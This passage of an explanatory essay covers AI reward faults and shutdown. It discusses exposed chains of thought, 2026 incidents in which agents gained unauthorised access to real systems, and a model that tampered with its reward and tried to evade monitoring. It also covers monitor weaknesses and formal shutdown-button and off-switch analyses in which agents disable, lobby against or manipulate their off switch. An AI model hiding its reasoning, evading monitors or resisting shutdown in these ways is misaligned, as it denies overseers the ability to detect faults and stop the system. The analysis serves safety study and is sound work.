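The spread resembles goal misgeneralisation because the model carried a habit beyond the situation in which the habit was rewarded. It does not meet the strict definition because the reward was already wrong in the Nerdy condition. It would come closer if OpenAI had wanted goblins only in that condition.

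The comparison of outputs for the same task is fairly convincing evidence about the reward, because it holds the subject of the answer fixed. But the 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how strongly the reward preferred creatures. The parallel rise with and without the prompt is consistent with both transfer and reused training data, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the personality, but the personality was the source of two-thirds of the goblins, so withdrawing it would have reduced mentions whatever had caused them. A better test would be to train a model from the start without the reward or the contaminated data.

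OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Indian Express reports that users who ran it through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to agents, noticed that it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins.

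For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's query, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which became public when OpenAI posted part of Codex on GitHub, days before it published its explanation. An instruction like this suppresses the words without removing the learned habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

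### Who could have caught these faults, and what a stop would have saved

The reversed sign was the easiest of the three faults to catch before it had any effect. A refactor should leave the results unchanged, so a programmer could have run the old and new code on the same few outputs and compared the values of R. Without the old code, the programmer could have caught the error by raising r by one and checking whether R went up.

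No test of that kind would have found the copying or the goblins. Someone had to look at what the reward favoured and ask whether it was what OpenAI wanted. For the summaries, someone had to read them and compare them with a crude baseline. The goblins were harder to catch, because a reviewer who read a hundred high-scoring Nerdy answers would probably have thought them suitably playful. The audit worked because by then people knew which words to look for.

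Stopping the run during training would have been most useful in the case of the reversed sign. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller halt training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt an assembly line. This seems right, because when labelling ran alongside training, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model had produced the text. A labeller might therefore have ended the run early in the night, and other labellers would have had much less obscene fiction to read.

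The labellers could object by rejecting the explicit text, but their choices reached GPT-2 only through r, which the bug reversed. If the program was also retraining the reward model on new labels that night, as it did in some of the experiments, each rejection would have made the reward model better at predicting what people disliked, and GPT-2 would have trained towards that. The cord would have worked because, like the relay on the warehouse robot's wheels, it bypasses the reward. GPT-2 could not choose whether to stop, unlike the AI in Carey's theoretical version of the sign error, which decides whether to obey.

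The same cord would not have stopped the copying in the summaries, because the labellers who could pull it liked the copies. A researcher would have had to pull it, but OpenAI says that drops in label quality often went undetected until a run was over.

Many people saw the fault in GPT-5, but none of them had much reason to stop anything, because one "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and only a count over many answers could show a problem. Switching off the faulty system would also have achieved less than it did in 2019, when OpenAI removed the fault by discarding the obscene GPT-2 and correcting the code. By the time OpenAI retired Nerdy, the creature words were already in the data that GPT-5.5 was learning from.

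## Grok, Claude and OpenAI's models: faults found late in running systems

Grok is a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, had to switch off its replies after it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A coding error caused the fault, as with the reversed sign in GPT-2's reward, which nobody had chosen. But this error brought back instructions that somebody had once written on purpose, so the fault also resembled the copied summaries, which involved no mistake in the code.

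### Sixteen hours of Grok

xAI updated some code that feeds into Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI paused Grok's replies at about 3 p.m. the next day. The team had noticed the problem that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours while people investigated.

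xAI said the update had accidentally added a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. To find the harmful lines, the team ran ablations, which means taking parts out and checking whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines. They told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok sometimes put engaging the user above its core values and amplified whatever views people had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

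xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and an instruction to match the tone of a post doesn't explain an extremist reply to an innocent one. xAI could answer that other posts in the thread had set the tone. Musk had given a different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts, which left it open to manipulation. The two explanations are compatible, since a chatbot told to match its users' tone would be too compliant, but Musk put more of the blame on users. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation on his blog with the caption "presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler".

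xAI's own ablations suggest that the three lines were necessary for the behaviour, but don't show that they were sufficient. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and another model with the same instructions might merely have been rude. If so, part of the fault lay in what Grok had learned in training, and deleting the lines would not have removed that part.

Loading the old instructions was a coding error, which a programmer could have found quickly by comparing the live instructions with the approved ones. But once the old instructions were loaded, Grok seems to have followed them fairly faithfully, which makes its replies a case of misspecification. If xAI had never retired those instructions, the same replies could have appeared without a coding error.

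xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new instructions on GitHub. Publication helps with the part that no code comparison can catch, because outsiders can then object to what the instructions ask for.

Stopping Grok was easy once xAI decided to do it. Anyone on X could see the fault, and xAI could switch Grok off without its cooperation.

### Rewards that could see the model's reasoning

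The faults that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 were in the training code, where users could not have seen them. Both companies' models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, called the *chain of thought*, or have other models read it, to look for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. They try not to let the text affect the reward the model gets in training.

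Suppose a model can't solve a programming task, writes "I'll fake the test result" and does so. A grader that sees this reasoning gives the model a lower score. The model can then regain the points either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If the grader can't detect the cheating any other way, both get the same reward, much as getting the coin and going right got the same reward in CoinRun.

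Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

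This was a coding error in carrying out a correct intention. It could still produce a value mismatch if a model learned to keep unwelcome thoughts out of its text, and fixing the code afterwards would not remove that habit.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. This would be expected if training had taught the model to control what it writes, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, and Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training. More reassuringly, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so it was not hiding useful steps in the exact wording. However, a paraphrase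 would not reveal a thought that the model left out altogether.

### Redwood Research's criticism

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier, separate error had exposed chains of thought to the oversight signal during the training of Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01% of samples but close to the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing that error. The same exposure had occurred with the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to prevent it.

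Redwood suggests checking for faults like the larger error by looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that all 100 examples miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the earlier error at least 99% of the time. Redwood also proposes a test that works at scale, which is to change only the chain of thought in a recorded episode, run the reward code again and see whether the score changes. It estimates that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

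Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments (tasks and the code that scores them) and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. Anthropic's later explanation fits that guess fairly well. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company traced the leak to several misconfigurations and said it had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

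In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

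While criticizing Anthropic, Redwood acknowledges that the company did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that Mythos Preview was safe, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. Redwood also doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

### Why this weakens the case for a stop

Exposing a model's chain of thought can remove the evidence that would lead someone to shut the model down, even though the off switch still works.

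Suppose that 1 model in 100 is planning sabotage, and that a monitor reading chains of thought flags 90% of those models and 1% of the others. If the monitor doesn't flag a model, the probability that the model is planning sabotage falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If training has taught models to leave such plans out of their text, so that the monitor flags only 30% of the models planning sabotage, the probability falls only to about 0.7%. These numbers are invented, but in general developers can't tell from the absence of a flag whether the monitor would catch most such models or miss most of them.

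Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect it, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. In some runs for recent models, the input to the graders (language models that score transcripts) had included the chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* goes through the evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found this measure unaffected, but it did not repeat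 the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on chains of thought, mostly with more affected samples than any of the released models had, and did not see substantial changes in the properties it examined.

The reviewer mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare events. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it only in those, that would be 15 episodes in a million (1.5% × 0.1%; the review prints a figure ten times too high). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before, so the overall score would not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

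If access to the reasoning affected the graders only weakly, the effect could also go unnoticed. Two graders without that access might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, and this would hide a 1% effect. Whether 1% matters depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret.

The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the error suppressed signs of power-seeking or something similarly concerning. Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The error may therefore have little effect on a monitor that halts individual actions, but people deciding whether to deploy the model at all may miss a warning without knowing it.

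A model's reasoning may still become less informative even if graders never see it. The model can learn from earlier models' outputs to leave things out, much as GPT-5.5 picked up goblins, and training on final answers can also change how it reasons. Redwood therefore warns against focusing too much on this one error.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately paused the work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also slowed down because of early evidence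 that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another from its own testing. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

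Anthropic named both kinds of cause for the incidents it reported in July. Someone had misconfigured an outside company's test, so the models had internet access although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic also said that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The British incident suggests that misconfiguration was not the whole problem, because the testers there had deliberately given the model internet access.

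Fortune (2026) reports that both companies also pointed to their training environments, where models can learn to earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic had seen this in February, when Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The notes look like a habit carried into the wrong setting, and the disclaimers exploited a flawed reward. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training. Unlike simply stopping the model, this also removed what it had learned.

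To test whether flawed environments could explain the summer's incidents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, this model attacked systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the hacking simulations. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show that cheating caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says it does not believe cheating was the only cause. The attempts to get around monitoring matter most for shutdown, because people often rely on monitors to know when to stop a run.

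OpenAI paused again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed it to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. As in Anthropic's July incidents, the error mattered because a model used it. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

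On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and this delay, unlike the company's previous one, stopped nothing that was already running. The aim was to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January (UA.News, 3 December 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap”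 on superintelligence*).

In all of these pauses, people halted the work from outside and didn't need a model to agree to stop, so they could use the same approach equally well against a misconfigured test or a learned habit. But somebody had to notice the fault in time. Under OpenAI's new procedure, a monitor pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune describes this pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own description, staff carry it out.

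A monitor of this kind can also have faults. In October, Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

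## The shutdown button with utility indifference

Utility indifference works inside the agent, unlike the training pauses of 2026. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI rigged with explosives and a person ready to detonate them at the first sign of betrayal. The AI has a reason to seize the explosives or the person. That reason would disappear if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful betrayal. But to set that value by hand, people would have to know what the AI counts as betrayal and how much it values betrayal, and then they could make betrayal worthless to it instead. Armstrong therefore proposed a correction that the AI calculates from its own utility function, whatever that function is. Arbital's online explainer, also titled *Utility indifference*, calls this the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility.

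### The formula

Soares and colleagues studied a variation with three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁, which may include tampering with the button. It then makes an observation o, from which it learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. The programmers supply two utility functions, U_N for normal operation and U_S for shutdown. Soares and colleagues call U_N "untrusted" because it is only a first attempt at writing down what the programmers want.

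The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to score outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. But if shutdown scores too low, the agent will provably give something up to prevent a press, and if it scores too high, the agent will give something up to cause one. Balancing the two scores at the start helps only briefly. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a setback lowers the score the agent expects from continuing to run, which makes a press attractive.

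So the design adds a compensation term f that follows the agent's expectations:

U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) without a press,

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) after a press,

where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

E stands for the expected value, given the first action and whether a press occurs. Suppose the warehouse robot expects a value of 10 from continuing to run and 0 from shutting down. The compensation is 10 − 0 = 10, so a press is worth 0 + 10 = 10, the same as no press. The robot would otherwise give up as much as 1 unit of value to make a press ten percentage points less likely, but the compensation leaves it no reason to give up anything. If a breakdown reduces the expected value of continuing to run to 3, the compensation also falls to 3.

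After a press, nothing the agent does next changes f, so only U_S affects its choice and the agent shuts down. Before a press, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press the button.

A button that replaces U_N with U_S is a simple case of changing an agent's values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an agent that can ask people what to value. It is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and it can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It knows that people will say cake if it asks. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would lead to three deaths at half weight, worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. An agent that is indifferent to the change has no such reason to avoid the question. Armstrong limits this indifference to changes that the designers have programmed the agent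 to accept, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to stop a stranger from rewriting its goals.

### Why the agent neglects its own button

With the compensation, the agent cares only about U_N, so it has no motive to fight the button. Suppose the robot has to write software for a conveyor belt. If the belt ignores the button, the robot saves a little effort and expects 10.01 instead of 10. But after a press, the belt would keep running and injure people, which U_S scores at −1,000.

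With the careless software, the compensation is 10.01 − (−1,000) = 1,010.01, and a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010.01 = 10.01. The robot therefore prefers the careless software whether or not it expects a press. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds for any saving and any harm, no matter their sizes. The robot also has no reason to take a second to report a loose wire in the button, or to give a successor a button.

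The minus sign in front of U_S in the compensation causes this failure, because the agent gets more compensation the worse the shutdown would go. Arbital's lesson is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own 2015 version avoids this failure but produces an agent that acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

### Why it may press the button when it is unlucky

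Their version also has a problem with gambles. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it expects 10 instead of 5.

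The arm doesn't affect how the coin lands. The agent only arranges for its bad luck to fall in the cases where it is compensated. An agent that can't reach its button could commit to doing something destructive after every setback, so that people press the button.

A later note, *indifference utility functions*, changes the comparison. It assumes that a press occasionally fails to take effect and compensates the agent with the value U_N would have after a failed press. In the coin example, a press means tails whether or not it takes effect, so the compensated value is 0 and the arm gains nothing. This seems to solve the problem in the coin example, provided the agent can't influence which presses fail. Armstrong had suggested in 2010 that the random event be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. The new comparison still subtracts U_S, so the agent has no more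 reason than before to look after its button.

### Interruptions that a learning agent ignores

The agents so far were given a utility function. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong ask how repeated stops affect an agent that is still learning from rewards. Their example is also a warehouse robot. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot therefore gets only 0.5 on average for an outdoor job, so it has a reason to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

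The solution is to override the robot's actions for a while and keep the override out of what it learns. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Many agents keep a table Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After receiving reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, the common method *Q-learning* moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over all the actions available next. A similar method, *Sarsa*, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. If an operator forces the robot to halt, Q-learning still values the situation by the best action available there. Sarsa includes the halt in its estimate, and the robot can learn to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it use an action that the robot would have chosen for itself.

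They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They prove this for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa, assuming the world has finitely many situations, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and it keeps trying every action. Interruptions must sometimes fail early on so that the agent can keep trying every action, but their chance of working can approach certainty over time. They also prove a weaker version, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

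Arbital objects that these agents tolerate interruption because they can't anticipate it. Q-learning calculates the value of each action as if the agent will always take the best action afterward, so the calculation leaves out the possibility of being stopped. An agent that understood what the operator's remote control does would be in the same position as the robot with the pallet. This objection seems right, and Orseau and Armstrong do not claim to cover agents that can rewrite themselves.

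They also assume that the reward function is correct. If it isn't, safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from correcting what the agent learns. A supervisor could halt the parcel-dropping robot fifty times a day, and it would still learn to drop parcels.

### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) returned to compensation and tested it in a simulated car factory run by an agent that predicts everything perfectly. At each of 25 steps, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby people about when to press a button. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps.

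Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. When one round of lobbying could delay it by a step and a half or more, the button was never pressed. Holtman then tried to balance the rewards by hand. With a reward of exactly 2 for each electric car made after the press, the agent stopped lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

Holtman's own compensation is

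f = V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where x is the state of the world at the moment of the press, and V_N and V_S are the future rewards that an agent would collect from there under the normal and the shutdown rewards. With this term, the agent built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards, and it never lobbied, however effective lobbying was.

Because the calculation starts from the state at the press, the compensation accounts for bad luck that has already happened. Holtman simulated a gamble in which losing stopped car production for one step and triggered the button, while winning doubled production. An agent based on the formula from Soares and colleagues gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent gambled only when the chance was at least 50%, so that gambling would produce at least as many cars on average as not gambling. It still ignored that losing would trigger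 the button.

Their formula also had a more basic problem in this factory. The agent often knew for certain that the button would be pressed, so the expected value *given no press* was undefined, like dividing by zero. Armstrong had warned of this in 2010.

Holtman proves that his agent acts exactly like a maximiser of the normal reward before the press and of the shutdown reward after it. The proof needs three assumptions:

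- The agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact.
- The rewards do not depend on which reward function is inside the agent.
- Nothing else in the world reacts to that difference either.

He added the third assumption because he couldn't complete the proof without it. He then found that, without this assumption, the agent could build a device that detects the shutdown reward function inside the agent and sabotages electric car production. The device would operate only in the imagined future used to calculate V_S. Making that future worse would increase the agent's compensation, and the agent would lose nothing after the real press. In simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press to get the compensation sooner. A revised formula closes this loophole and no longer needs the second and third assumptions.

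Holtman partly answers the problem of neglect. He argues that Soares and colleagues found this neglect partly because nothing in their model can alter the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect that function. In his model, the function is part of the world, and the agent does protect it, including the shutdown part if there is any chance the button will be pressed. But the agent would give up the compensation term for a bribe of six petrol cars. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe needed rose to about 5,006 cars.

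Another penalty, for losing the ability to carry out the shutdown task, made the agent build a second assembly line that it could stop. This penalty would not have the same effect on a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars.

Holtman doesn't prove that the agent will leave the button alone. The agent was willing to disable it when doing so raised production by 1% for one step. He suggests making interference harder, for example with a remote centre that keeps sending signed permission to continue. If the messages stop, the agent treats that as a button press. The repairs are convincing within the model, but they need a programmer who can write the reward function and an agent that maximises it. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* still treats the problem as unsolved.

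### Putting errors into the design

Suppose U_S gives the robot 0 for stopping after a press and −5 for carrying on, and everything else is as in the first example. The table shows the effect of one error at a time. The payments are the most the robot would give up to make a press ten percentage points less likely.

| Error | Value of running on | Value of a press | Before a press | After a press |
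|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Pays nothing | Stops |
| U_N wrong | 40 | 40 | Pays nothing | Stops |
| Sign of U_S reversed | 10 | 10 | Pays nothing | Carries on |
| Compensation missing | 10 | 0 | Pays up to 1 | Stops |
| Sign of compensation reversed | 10 | −10 | Pays up to 2 | Stops |

The design handles a wrong U_N best. The robot may value a shift spent dropping parcels at 40, but the compensation is then also 40. This works whether the designers had a bad idea or a programmer mistyped a sign, as long as the mistake is inside U_N. People can press the button without knowing what the mistake is, but they have to find it before switching the robot on again, because a press gives the robot no information about what was wrong.

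The version that Soares and colleagues studied has an exception. When U_N is wrong, people tend to press the button just when the robot is doing well by its own standard. Suppose a shift offers either fragile parcels to drop, worth 10, or none, worth 0, with equal probability, and the supervisor presses the button whenever she sees a parcel fall. No press then means no drops, so the robot expects 0. If it covers the camera, a press no longer depends on the drops, so it expects 5. It would therefore sacrifice up to 5 units to cover the camera. Holtman's compensation avoids this because the amount set at the moment of the press already includes the value of the fragile parcels.

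Errors in U_S affect what happens after the button is pressed. Even without a typo, U_S is hard to write. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is ordered to shut down while constructing a building. If it drops the controls of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, and if it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for days. Holtman would rather use U_S to make the agent accept a new U_N quickly, so that people can decide how it should stop once they know the situation. That makes U_S easier to write, but people still depend on U_S being correct. If its sign is reversed, the robot lets the supervisor press the button and then drives on. The compensation can't prevent this, because it is the same whether the robot stops or not.

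A reversed compensation is harder to notice. A press is now worth 0 − 10 = −10 against 10 for running on, so the robot has twice as much reason to prevent it as a robot with no compensation at all. (If it expected to *lose* 10 by running on, the same typo would make it seek a press.) Yet it still stops correctly after a press, so it would pass a test in which someone presses the button. A better check, from Armstrong's 2010 paper, is to calculate the expected utility with and without the press and see whether the two are equal. Here they would be −10 with the press and 10 without it. A programmer could do this before the robot moves, given a human-readable version of its utility function.

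The worst typo would reverse the sign of all of U, as probably happened to GPT-2's total reward. The robot would then work against U_N until someone pressed the button, and against U_S afterwards, so the error that gave people a reason to stop the robot would also disable the button. A relay on the wheels would still work, as would the override that Orseau and Armstrong describe, because both bypass the reward.

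This assumes that the robot pursues the U its programmers wrote. A trained system may pursue something else, as the canteen robot did when it learned to value red doors. Even if its designers included the compensation in its training reward, it might not learn to value it. If it did learn to value the 10 units, it might value an afternoon of red doors at 30, and it would still have a reason to park a pallet in front of the button.

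## The off-switch game: an AI that is unsure what people want

A robot built on utility indifference learns nothing when its supervisor presses the button. A robot built on value learning treats the press as evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want. If its only aim is to give her what she wants, that evidence gives it its own reason to stop.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a small game based on this idea to test when that reason is strong enough. They thought the design by Soares and colleagues makes a robot at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, and they wanted a robot that would prefer to keep the switch working.

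### Act, stop or ask

The robot is considering one action, which would be worth U to the human. It wants to make her utility as high as possible but doesn't know U, so it works with a probability for each value U might have. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth U. Disabling the off switch counts as this.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it announces the action and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

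Suppose for now that the human knows U and is rational, so she allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, which is max(U, 0). Without asking, the robot can only pick whichever of acting and stopping is better on average, and that is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

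The gain is never negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average, E[max(U, 0)], is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, the gain is greater than zero.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot could restack a shelf over lunch. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that this is worth +10 to the supervisor and 0.4 that it is worth −10, perhaps because she has her own system for that shelf. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, or 4 more, because she stops the robot whenever restacking would do harm. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off or provoke her into pressing the switch, since it would lose the 10 points in the cases where she would have let it go ahead.

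The robot has a reason to leave the switch working because the supervisor's decision to press it depends on U. If lightning instead tripped the switch 40% of the time, whatever the value of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better by disabling the switch and acting.

U depends on facts as well as tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know exactly what a person values and still need an off switch, because the person may know something about the world that the robot doesn't. For example, the supervisor may have seen an electrician go into the aisle.

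### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

and acting is still worth 2. At e = 0.4 the two are equal, and if she errs more often than that, the robot does better by not asking.

More generally, if the robot gives a probability p that the action is worth +10 rather than −10, the gain over acting is 10(1 − p − e). So the robot defers only if the supervisor's chance of error, e, is below its own, 1 − p. A robot that is 60% sure will defer to almost anybody, while one that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain of +10 loses 10e by deferring, so it has a reason to bypass any human who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version: for a robot that is certain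 of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. (Their formula for this result prints its two cases the wrong way round, but the conclusion stands.)

Real people don't make the same number of mistakes whatever the stakes. The paper therefore also considers a *noisily rational* human, who mostly errs when little depends on the answer. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

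where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how unreliable she is. She allows an action worth β about 73% of the time and one worth 3β about 95% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of approving increases with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss when the robot is unsure of U and her answers track U closely.

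As an example of when a robot should not defer, the paper describes a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. That seems right, but the same reasoning that leads a robot to keep its supervisor's off switch working would lead it to disable the switch if it had little doubt about what to do and considered her judgment as poor as a toddler's.

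*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* drops the assumptions about bell curves and noise, so it covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who programs a robot for unknown customers, and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making the robot less sure than that gave it a stronger reason to wait and ask, but also made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. If a designer uses artificial doubt to make a complex system defer, few people are likely to want to buy it.

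### When obedience costs value

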